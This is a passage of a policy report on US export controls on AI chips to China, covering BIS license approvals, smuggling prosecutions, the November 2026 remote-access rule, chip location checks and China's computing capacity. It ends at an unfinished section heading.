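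A challenger could still argue that the tariff is an export tax collected early. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court said the Constitution bars duties on goods "by reason or because of their exportation or intended exportation". The tariff covers two chips that BIS had just made eligible for export to China, it exempts the main American uses, and its rate matches the cut of China sales the President had announced. The government would answer that the tariff taxes an import, that it also applies to some chips that stay in the country, and that courts should not search for another motive behind a lawful tariff. The tariff would probably survive a challenge under ECRA's ban on fees. The constitutional question is closer, but courts may never hear it, because the importers best placed to sue are Nvidia and AMD, which both need licenses from the Commerce Department.

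### What BIS approved

Until November 2026 the public could see the January policy but not the decisions BIS made under it. On November 19 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release the records, using ECRA's exception for cases where secrecy would harm the national interest. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) called the release the most detailed disclosure in the law's history. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS had approved 879,868, about one in four, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

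The table groups the approvals that EconoTimes listed by parent company. The last row is the remainder.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total | Named by the committee as on the Pentagon list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Tencent (games and messaging) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance (TikTok's founder) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | No |
| Alibaba (retail and cloud) | 75,000 | – | 75,000 | Yes |
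| DiDi (ride-hailing) | – | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | – | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Baidu (search) | 43,000 | – | 43,000 | Yes |
| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | – | 4,000 | Yes |
| All other approvals | | | 307,868 | |

Seven of the approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips. BIS was probably limiting how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier, although the January rule contains no such limit. ByteDance and Tencent each reached twice that number by buying from both Nvidia and AMD, with a subsidiary as the AMD customer. The requests had been much larger. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated summary of the documents, describes one Nvidia application to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s. Under the 50% cap, Nvidia would have needed to ship 890,000 to American customers first.

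In six months, BIS approved more than 17 times as many chips for China as the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed India in three years.

The four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review. This is partly because the Pentagon listed some buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses, but it had already listed Tencent in January 2025. The January rule excludes "military end users" as BIS defines them, and the Pentagon applies a broader test that also covers companies contributing to China's merger of civilian and military industry. BIS could therefore approve Tencent without breaking its own rule. But the Defense Department has a say in license reviews, so it must have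 agreed to these sales, let its deadline pass or lost the argument. A BIS spokesperson said only that several agencies take part in licensing decisions.

The committee also found that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, including some that named companies the committee suspects are fronts for smugglers. Commerce defended its approach by citing the January rule's extra security conditions.

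### What reached China

The released records, dated May 11, 2026, show approvals but no shipments. Two months later, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few" chips had shipped under these licenses and called the quantity trivial. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Commerce had by then approved about ten Chinese firms as buyers.

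The Chinese government was a large part of the reason H200 sales were low. When BIS issued the rule in January, the White House AI adviser David Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). Reuters reported that month that Chinese customs officials had told shipping agents the H200 was not permitted, and later that the Chinese government had cleared some purchases by large technology companies. In November the analyst Patrick Moorhead still attributed the low sales to Beijing's refusal to authorize imports. Chinese officials had their own reason to keep the H200 out because they wanted to protect demand for domestic chips.

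Shipments picked up after Kessler's testimony. In November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from the H200 and related chips in China, according to Inquisitr. At an assumed $27,000 per chip, that would be about 89,000 chips, or a tenth of the number BIS had approved. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion, and roughly half of what the H20 had brought in during the quarter when the government stopped its sale.

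Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Its forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-center processors there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). For most of 2026, Chinese import policy probably limited H200 sales more than BIS did. The approvals are still evidence of what the US government considered acceptable.

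### Security rule or trade concession?

The rare earth dispute gives defenders of bargaining a good argument. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and American manufacturers could not have replaced that supply quickly. The administration needed to offer something China wanted, and giving up the Affiliates Rule was a fairly small concession because BIS could bring it back.

Licensing also lets officials make distinctions that they cannot make with a general rule. A TPP limit applies equally to a carmaker and a cloud company, but BIS could approve 4,000 chips for BYD and 75,000 for Alibaba, attach conditions, and revoke a license if a buyer broke them. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, concluded from the one-in-four approval rate that BIS was not approving everything "willy nilly".

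These are good arguments for examining each buyer, but they do not justify charging for approval. A 25% tariff is the same for a harmless buyer as for a dangerous one, and it gives the government a financial interest in approving both. The UAE's investments in the United States do nothing to prevent someone from misusing a chip in Abu Dhabi. The security conditions attached to the Gulf licenses might prevent misuse, and BIS could have imposed them without asking for investment.

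The administration also never gave a security explanation that covers all of its decisions. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell in April 2025, it is hard to see why a far more powerful chip was acceptable in December. Perhaps Chinese chips had improved, so withholding American ones achieved less and had more drawbacks. If officials believed that, they could have raised the published thresholds and given their evidence. Because they kept the thresholds and made exceptions instead, outsiders could not tell whether BIS had changed its view of the danger or the White House had found a better use for the controls. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS appeared to have approved the licenses with "little scrutiny", and several bills in Congress would limit its discretion.

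Bargaining also changes how foreign governments and companies respond to the next control. China answered the Affiliates Rule with rare earth restrictions and got the rule suspended within weeks, so it has good reason to do the same again. American companies have learned to take their case to the President. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump shortly before the government reversed itself on the H20 in July 2025, and met him again in August, two days before BIS reportedly began issuing the licenses.

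## How do smuggling and rented computing weaken the controls?

A Chinese company that cannot get a license can still use American AI chips if it buys smuggled ones or rents time on chips in another country. Smuggling has been illegal since the chip controls began. Renting was generally lawful until November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses for large rentals.

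### How many chips do smugglers move?

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide partly because they relied heavily on press reports of individual deals and had to judge how many deals reporters had missed.

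In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government stopped sales of the H20. It based this estimate on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew of the deals. At an assumed $60,000 per chip, that would be about 17,000 chips. The true number was probably higher, since the newspaper could count only the deals it found.

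The research firm SemiAnalysis has a much larger figure. Its data show that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that would be 750,000 to 1 million chips, roughly as many as BIS approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026. The figure seems to be a running total, so it does not necessarily conflict with an estimate of 140,000 for 2024 alone.

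### The criminal cases

Prosecutors have better evidence than analysts, but only about the smuggling networks they catch. The table lists the main US cases from 2025 and early 2026, using the Justice Department's descriptions.

| Announced | Court district | What prosecutors described | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Central California | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips, including H100s | Two people charged |
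| November 2025 | Middle Florida | 400 A100s exported; further shipments of H100 systems and 50 H200s stopped | Four people charged |
| December 2025 | Southern Texas | At least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported | One man and his company had pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| March 2026 | Southern New York | Servers worth about $2.5 billion sold to a company in Southeast Asia, with at least $510 million worth sent on to China in about three weeks | Three people charged, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro |

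Apart from the Texas guilty pleas, these were allegations not yet tested in court. If the New York allegation is right, the lowest smuggling estimates are too low, at least for 2025. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its server, $510 million would buy about 12,750 chips. One network would then have moved more chips in three weeks than the low estimate for all smugglers in 2024.

The Justice Department announced the Texas case on December 8, 2025, the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The law had not changed, so unlicensed shipments were still a crime. But prosecutors now had to explain why smuggling the chip was dangerous when the President was willing to allow its sale.

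### A small agency with a large task

BIS enforces the chip controls along with rules on thousands of other goods, from machine tools to police equipment. Congress raised its budget from $191 million in fiscal 2025 to $235 million in fiscal 2026, which is about what Nvidia takes in every four and a half hours at the rate of its latest quarterly revenue. BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2025, including those who write rules and process licenses.

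The shortage is worst overseas. In mid-2025 BIS had one export control officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australasia, although prosecutors say smugglers routed chips through Southeast Asia in several of the cases above. An officer can count the chips in a data center, but the owner can move them the following week, and a second visit would mean skipping another buyer.

BIS does have help. The Justice Department brings the criminal cases, Homeland Security investigators work on many of them, and a few manufacturers know who first bought most of the chips. Enforcement can also have an effect without stopping every shipment. The Financial Times found that smuggled Blackwell servers sold in China for about 50% more than the usual American price. A well-funded AI company may still pay that price, especially if it can't get such chips any other way.

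### Megaspeed and Nvidia

BIS relies on sellers to know their customers, and the investigation of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, has raised doubts about how well that works. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a timeline from the Justice and Commerce departments. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after finding signs that someone might be diverting chips. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an inspection in Singapore with local law enforcement. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

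None of this establishes that Megaspeed broke the law. A company can stop selling to a customer as a precaution, and the Justice Department's statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

The case became a national story in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, according to a report by The Hill cited in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. A headline in The Information, which also published *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, put the related sales at more than $7 billion. The two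 figures may cover different periods or transactions.

The relationship matters to export policy even if Megaspeed diverted nothing. A manufacturer's staff are supposed to ask a large customer hard questions about its owners and clients, and they may find that difficult if the customer has a personal tie to their chief executive. Senior House Democrats have asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to say by December 1 whether Nvidia contacted investigators, and whether anyone halted Commerce's inquiry or handed it to the Justice Department.

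Johnson mentions the possibility that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. The company is also suspected of selling remote access to Chinese customers, as McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Sending restricted chips to China without a license would have been illegal throughout the period, but renting chips located in Southeast Asia to a Chinese company would probably have been legal.

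### Why renting was lawful

The export controls apply to the physical chips. Before November 2026, a seller had to ask where a chip was going, who was receiving it and, in some cases, how the recipient would use it. If a Malaysian company lawfully bought a thousand H100s and kept them in Malaysia, it could generally rent their computing power to a Beijing company that was barred from buying the chips.

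Long before the chip controls, BIS concluded that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) did not cover the supply of computing power over a network. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009. BIS reaffirmed it in 2014. It took a similar view of software that a foreign customer could use on an American server but not download.

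This made little difference when customers rented computers to run websites or payroll software. It mattered much more once the United States was trying to keep Chinese companies from training large AI models, because a developer can train a model without owning the machines. iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips after BIS restricted them, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

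BIS had already partly closed this gap in May 2025, when it warned sellers that they might need a license if they knew a data center would train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or for work on weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial developers could still rent computing power, and a seller would rarely know what a customer's customer intended to do with a model.

### Does ECRA cover a cloud service?

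The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers exports and transfers of items, but a customer in Shanghai who logs in to a data center in Malaysia may receive no commodity, software or technology. The chips stay in Malaysia, and the customer gets the result of a calculation. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that existing controls do not clearly cover this arrangement and that Congress should clarify BIS's authority. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* is more guarded and refers to what "many perceive to be a gap".

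BIS responds that its November rule still regulates the chips. A manufacturer that ships processors to a Malaysian data center is clearly exporting or reexporting an item, and BIS has long required licenses for goods intended for particular uses. The new rule adds another such use. BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls", which seems right for new shipments.

BIS's position is weaker when the data center already has the chips. Nothing is shipped when the operator signs a contract with a Chinese customer, so BIS relies on the argument that a change in how the chips are used is an in-country transfer. The operator could reply that it is still the end user and still uses the chips to run a cloud service, as it did when they arrived. It could also cite BIS's opinions from 2009 and 2014.

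Critics can cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, as evidence that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. The evidence is only modest, since Congress sometimes passes laws to settle a doubt rather than to grant new authority.

A court may not rule on the question soon. Section 1762 blocks ordinary lawsuits against the rule, and a company arguing that BIS had exceeded its powers would face the very demanding test the D.C. Circuit applied in *Changji*. An operator charged with a crime would have a better opportunity, because it could argue that the statute did not cover what it had done, and judges tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. In the meantime, most operators will probably comply because they want to keep buying American chips.

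### The earlier plan for customer checks

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a different way to deal with rented computing. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report any transaction that could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

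The department based this proposal on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act rather than ECRA. The emergency powers act covers transactions with foreigners more broadly, so the government did not have to show that an item had moved. The proposal's main purpose was to gather information, although it would also have let the department restrict particular customers or countries. In January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

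The January 2026 policy, published in the Federal Register, keeps some of the idea behind the 2024 proposal by requiring Chinese buyers of the H200 to screen their customers. But the 2024 proposal would have covered data centers in the United States, and the November 2026 rule does not appear to. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, no chip leaves the country, and the EAR counts a transfer as "in-country" only if it happens within a foreign country. According to EconoTimes, a group of senators wrote to Commerce on November 12 about a related problem, asking it to address the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

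### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its remote-access rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced AI chip to get a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

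Computing power is significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total. That limit allows up to 757 H200s (15,832 TPP each) or 333 Blackwell B200s (36,000 each). Nvidia commonly sells these chips in servers of eight, so a data center could provide a Chinese company with at most 41 full B200 servers.

BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, an operator might provide a Chinese company with 200 B200s in Johor and another 200 in Kuala Lumpur. Each site supplies 7.2 million TPP, which is below the limit, but if the sites are linked, the total is 14.4 million and the operator needs a license.

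An operator that starts renting to Chinese customers above the limit after acquiring the chips needs a license, even if it bought them secondhand. It cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into foreign-made equipment, because BIS does not apply its usual exemption for goods with only a small share of American content.

Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The license review can take 90 days or longer, so an operator that applied on the first day might still be waiting at the deadline.

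BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. It said these systems do not pose the same security threat. Operators must meet reporting and customer-checking conditions to use the exemption.

The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor. American-owned companies are excluded from this requirement only, so an American cloud company can receive chips in Johor without a license, but section 744.24 still applies if it wants to rent 1,000 H200s there to a Chinese developer.

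The resulting policy treats similar amounts of computing very differently. The table shows how the policy applies to a Chinese company that wants to use 1,000 chips (300 in the fourth row).

| Arrangement | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Import them into China from the United States | Case-by-case review | Presumption of denial |
| Put them in its own data center in Singapore | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
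| Rent them from another company's data center abroad | Case-by-case review | Case-by-case review |
| Rent 300 of them abroad | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| Rent them in the United States | Apparently not covered | Apparently not covered |

BIS is thus more open to Chinese companies renting Blackwell chips abroad than buying them. This makes sense because the US government can end a rental by pressuring the operator, but it has little hope of recovering a chip from China.

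The Commerce Department may not have made these choices, since BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with directing and writing the rule. The Information reported that the rule could help Commerce respond to the criticism it faced at the time.

### Objections from industry

The operators' most reasonable objection is to how BIS treats past projects. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier data centers "contestable". A company that built a data center for Chinese customers in 2024 could have read BIS's published opinions, concluded that the business was lawful and borrowed money on that basis. BIS gives such a company 90 days and lets it apply for a license. The rule also says that operators who miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to cut off their chip supply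 than a plan to fine them for past conduct.

The rule has already affected the market. Companies had delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business by December 5, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. BIS intended to stop some of these rentals. The delays are harder to justify for Malaysian or Brazilian companies with no Chinese customers. BIS could limit the damage by deciding their applications quickly, though that may be difficult with its present staff.

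Earlier bills on the same subject drew broader objections. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that such restrictions would probably limit innovation in the United States as well as in rival countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described foreign governments as wary of American authority over a service that crosses borders. BIS now says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion, which gives those governments more reason for concern. China's government called the new controls "economic coercion", according to an Associated Press report quoted by EconoTimes.

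In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, welcomed the rule as a step against loopholes that China had exploited "for years". President Trump went further on November 20. He told reporters, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries," and promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that built them. The rule contains no such ban, and Trump said he had not yet briefed his officials.

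### Will the rental limit work?

The threshold is low enough to prevent a Chinese company from training a frontier model within a single unlicensed rental. In January 2025 BIS expected a frontier training run to need roughly 320,000 H100 equivalents by 2026, more than 400 times the computing power of 757 H200s. Smaller training runs are still possible. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s. The H800 has the same TPP as the H200, so at the same efficiency 757 H200s could do that work in about five months.

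The limit is less useful against companies that want to run finished models. Training is hard to split across separate rentals, but user requests are mostly independent, so a company can spread them across data centers. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training more models in China and running them overseas. BIS could lower the threshold or count each customer's rentals across unrelated operators, but no operator knows what its competitors are renting out.

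BIS also has to trust operators to identify their customers. A customer may be a new firm in Singapore with no obvious connection to China, so the operator has to trace its owners and find out whether it is passing the computing power on to someone else. Customers can also misdescribe their work. An H200 that ranks videos can also train a language model, so the recommender exemption depends on reports that an outsider would find hard to check.

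The best answer to these doubts is that operators have a lot to lose. A data center that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips needs to stay on good terms with BIS, and its banks and American customers will ask whether it complies. These pressures should work well on large, established companies but will work less well on a firm set up to serve one Chinese client, which may not plan to be in business when the next generation arrives.

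### Checking where a chip is

BIS could make smuggling harder by requiring chips to support rough location checks. The usual proposal uses signal travel time. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far it can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond.

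Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be across the border in Johor. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 600 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometers. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds. Someone who had moved the chip could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the reply arrive sooner without extracting the key or having another chip answer in its place.

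Regular location checks would help BIS decide where to send its few inspectors. Officers now have little information for choosing which warehouses and data centers to visit. With the checks, they could focus on chips that had stopped responding or had started responding too slowly. Some of these chips would be broken, unplugged or on a slow network, so a failed check would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove smuggling.

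In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had developed software that could estimate a chip's location partly from response times, which data center customers could choose to install. Smugglers will not install it voluntarily, so it would help enforcement much more if it were compulsory, as the proposed Chip Security Act would make it for exported chips. Nvidia has argued against building "kill switches" or backdoors into its products, because hackers could exploit them and foreign customers would stop trusting American chips. The concern about trust is serious, since Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20. But a location check only has to report a delay and a signature, so it does not need a kill switch, though a poorly designed check could still create a security flaw.

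Location checks would do nothing about rented computing, because a chip in Johor reports the same location whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. To enforce the 12 million TPP limit, BIS needs records of which customers are renting chips, how many each is using and who owns each customer.

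## Have the controls held back AI development in China?

Chinese developers have far less computing power than their American competitors, probably in large part because of the chip controls. It is harder to show that the controls have delayed Chinese models. In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were about half a year behind the best American ones, close to the average gap since 2023.

### What would count as an effect

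The controls could hold back Chinese AI by leaving developers with fewer chips, delaying their models, making training more expensive, or leaving them unable to serve everyone who wants to use a finished model. These effects don't always occur together. A company with few chips can devote nearly all of them to one training run, release a strong model on time, and then have to turn customers away.

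Measuring any of these effects requires guessing what China would have had without the controls. Chinese companies stockpiled parts before new rules took effect, and they also rent American chips abroad. Smugglers supplied perhaps a third of China's AI computing power through 2025, according to the middle estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The Chinese government has also kept out many chips that Washington was willing to sell, so either government's restrictions could explain a developer's shortage of chips in 2026.

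The tightest controls may also be too recent to have had their full effect. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and BIS did not restrict high-bandwidth memory until December 2024. Companies need a year or more to build data centers and train models in them.

### Shares of the world's computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and data on Chinese production to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese figure includes chips China makes itself. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, which are a chip's TPP divided by that of an Nvidia H100.

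Epoch AI has also counted chips by owner instead of location. By that count, Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and their share had been falling. The count leaves out smuggled chips, which would raise the share to about 7.5% if they made up a third of China's total.

Neither count adds the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad to China's total. Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 graphics processors from Oracle in Southeast Asia, according to China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). If these were Nvidia B300s, each with 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, the deal would give Tencent the equivalent of about 340,000 H100s. BIS has required a license for rentals of that size since November 2026. Figures for computing clusters inside China are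 also incomplete because they cover only systems that researchers have verified, so Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated them as lower bounds.

The largest known Chinese sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that Huawei has filled with its own chips at a cost of about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI uses satellite images of the site's cooling equipment and other evidence to estimate its capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, which is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

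Chinese companies have less money as well as fewer chips. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's investment in AI infrastructure at 15% to 20% of the American level. China's computing power since 2022 is a similar share, about 14% of the American total (10 ÷ 72). The controls account for some of the investment gap, because companies cannot spend money on chips that nobody will sell them. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Without the controls, China would surely have more chips, but probably not as many as the United States.

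### Huawei's memory problem

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, so its output is a good guide to what the country can make for itself. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, which are also much faster. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei's is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. If the chips that BIS approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026 were all H200s, they would supply as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 production.

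Epoch AI built up its estimate from the memory Huawei could obtain, since memory is what limits production.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---:|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

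A third of these chips need foreign memory. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of it before the December 2024 control, enough for one or two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The stockpile exists largely because BIS waited more than two years after restricting AI chips to restrict the memory that goes into them.

If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers could give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, so the overall gap is almost 200 to 1. Epoch AI expects Chinese manufacturers to narrow the memory gap to 11 to 1 by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to 9 to 1, which would leave the overall gap at about 100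 to 1.

These forecasts depend on guesses about factories that are still expanding. As a check, Epoch AI modeled a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, in which China can make 18 times as much of this memory as at the end of 2026. In that case, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028.

Making the processors themselves seems to be less of a bottleneck. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei relies on, would soon have enough capacity for millions of Ascend processors a month. But according to estimates quoted by Tom's Hardware, SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, while TSMC takes about three months for similar chips.

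### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

SMIC also cannot make the most advanced chips, because the Dutch and American controls keep it from buying the best lithography machines. Its leading process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its next generation of chips. The table shows the resulting gap, using Epoch AI's figures for the Ascend and B300. Both prices are rough, and the Ascend price is an assumption.

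| Chip | First shipments | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Price |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 (planned) | 8,000 | 4,000 | $20,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 3,350 | – |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's best chip is half as fast as one that Nvidia first shipped four years earlier, though it has more than three times the TPP of the H20. A Chinese developer who relies on it pays about 3.4 times as much as a buyer of Nvidia's B300s for the same amount of arithmetic. The two chips cost the same per gigabyte per second of memory bandwidth, however, and running a finished model often depends mainly on bandwidth, so the extra cost falls mostly on training.

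Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 chips, and the next is supposed to link 8,192, while Nvidia's standard system links 72. Nvidia's chips can all exchange data at full speed simultaneously. In Huawei's larger system, data going to a distant chip has to share connections with other traffic, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips.

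Software is the weakest part of Chinese AI chips. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI had earlier described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicted that developers would keep choosing Western chips for training when they could get them.

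DeepSeek's latest plans fit this prediction. It intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by TechNode (2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek wants to use them to answer users and currently has no plans to train models on them.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

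Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. Such statements are useful evidence, but a developer may complain because it wants Washington to relax the controls, and may not disclose how many smuggled chips it has.

Companies' behavior when they run short of computing power is more convincing evidence. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released a very large model called Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reported that within days the company had stopped taking new subscribers because it did not have enough computing power to meet demand. Moonshot gave up revenue when interest in its product was highest. The shortage limited how many people could use the model but did not stop Moonshot from training it.

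*The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026) reports that the White House said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If Moonshot rented the chips, that would generally have been lawful at the time. In November Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China, where BIS does not allow them. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model.

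The shortage extends well beyond Moonshot. China Money Network estimates the 2026 supply of Chinese AI chips at about 3.5 million, including a million made overseas, and demand at more than 5 million. Large companies have been filling the gap with Nvidia workstation cards that BIS does not restrict. These are good enough for simpler tasks, and Chinese buyers have reportedly ordered more than two million of the next version.

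### DeepSeek's surprise and what came after

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. Investors took it as proof that China could match American models with little computing power, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day as a result. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed.

R1 was weaker evidence for that than it seemed. DeepSeek had built it on V3, which it trained on H800s, chips that the badly designed October 2022 rule had allowed. R1 therefore showed what a skilled team could do with those chips, but not what it could do under the tighter 2023 rule.

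DeepSeek then lost ground for a while. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found later in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones. By November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model, though still behind the American leaders. DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026, and two other Chinese developers soon passed it.

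### How far behind are Chinese models?

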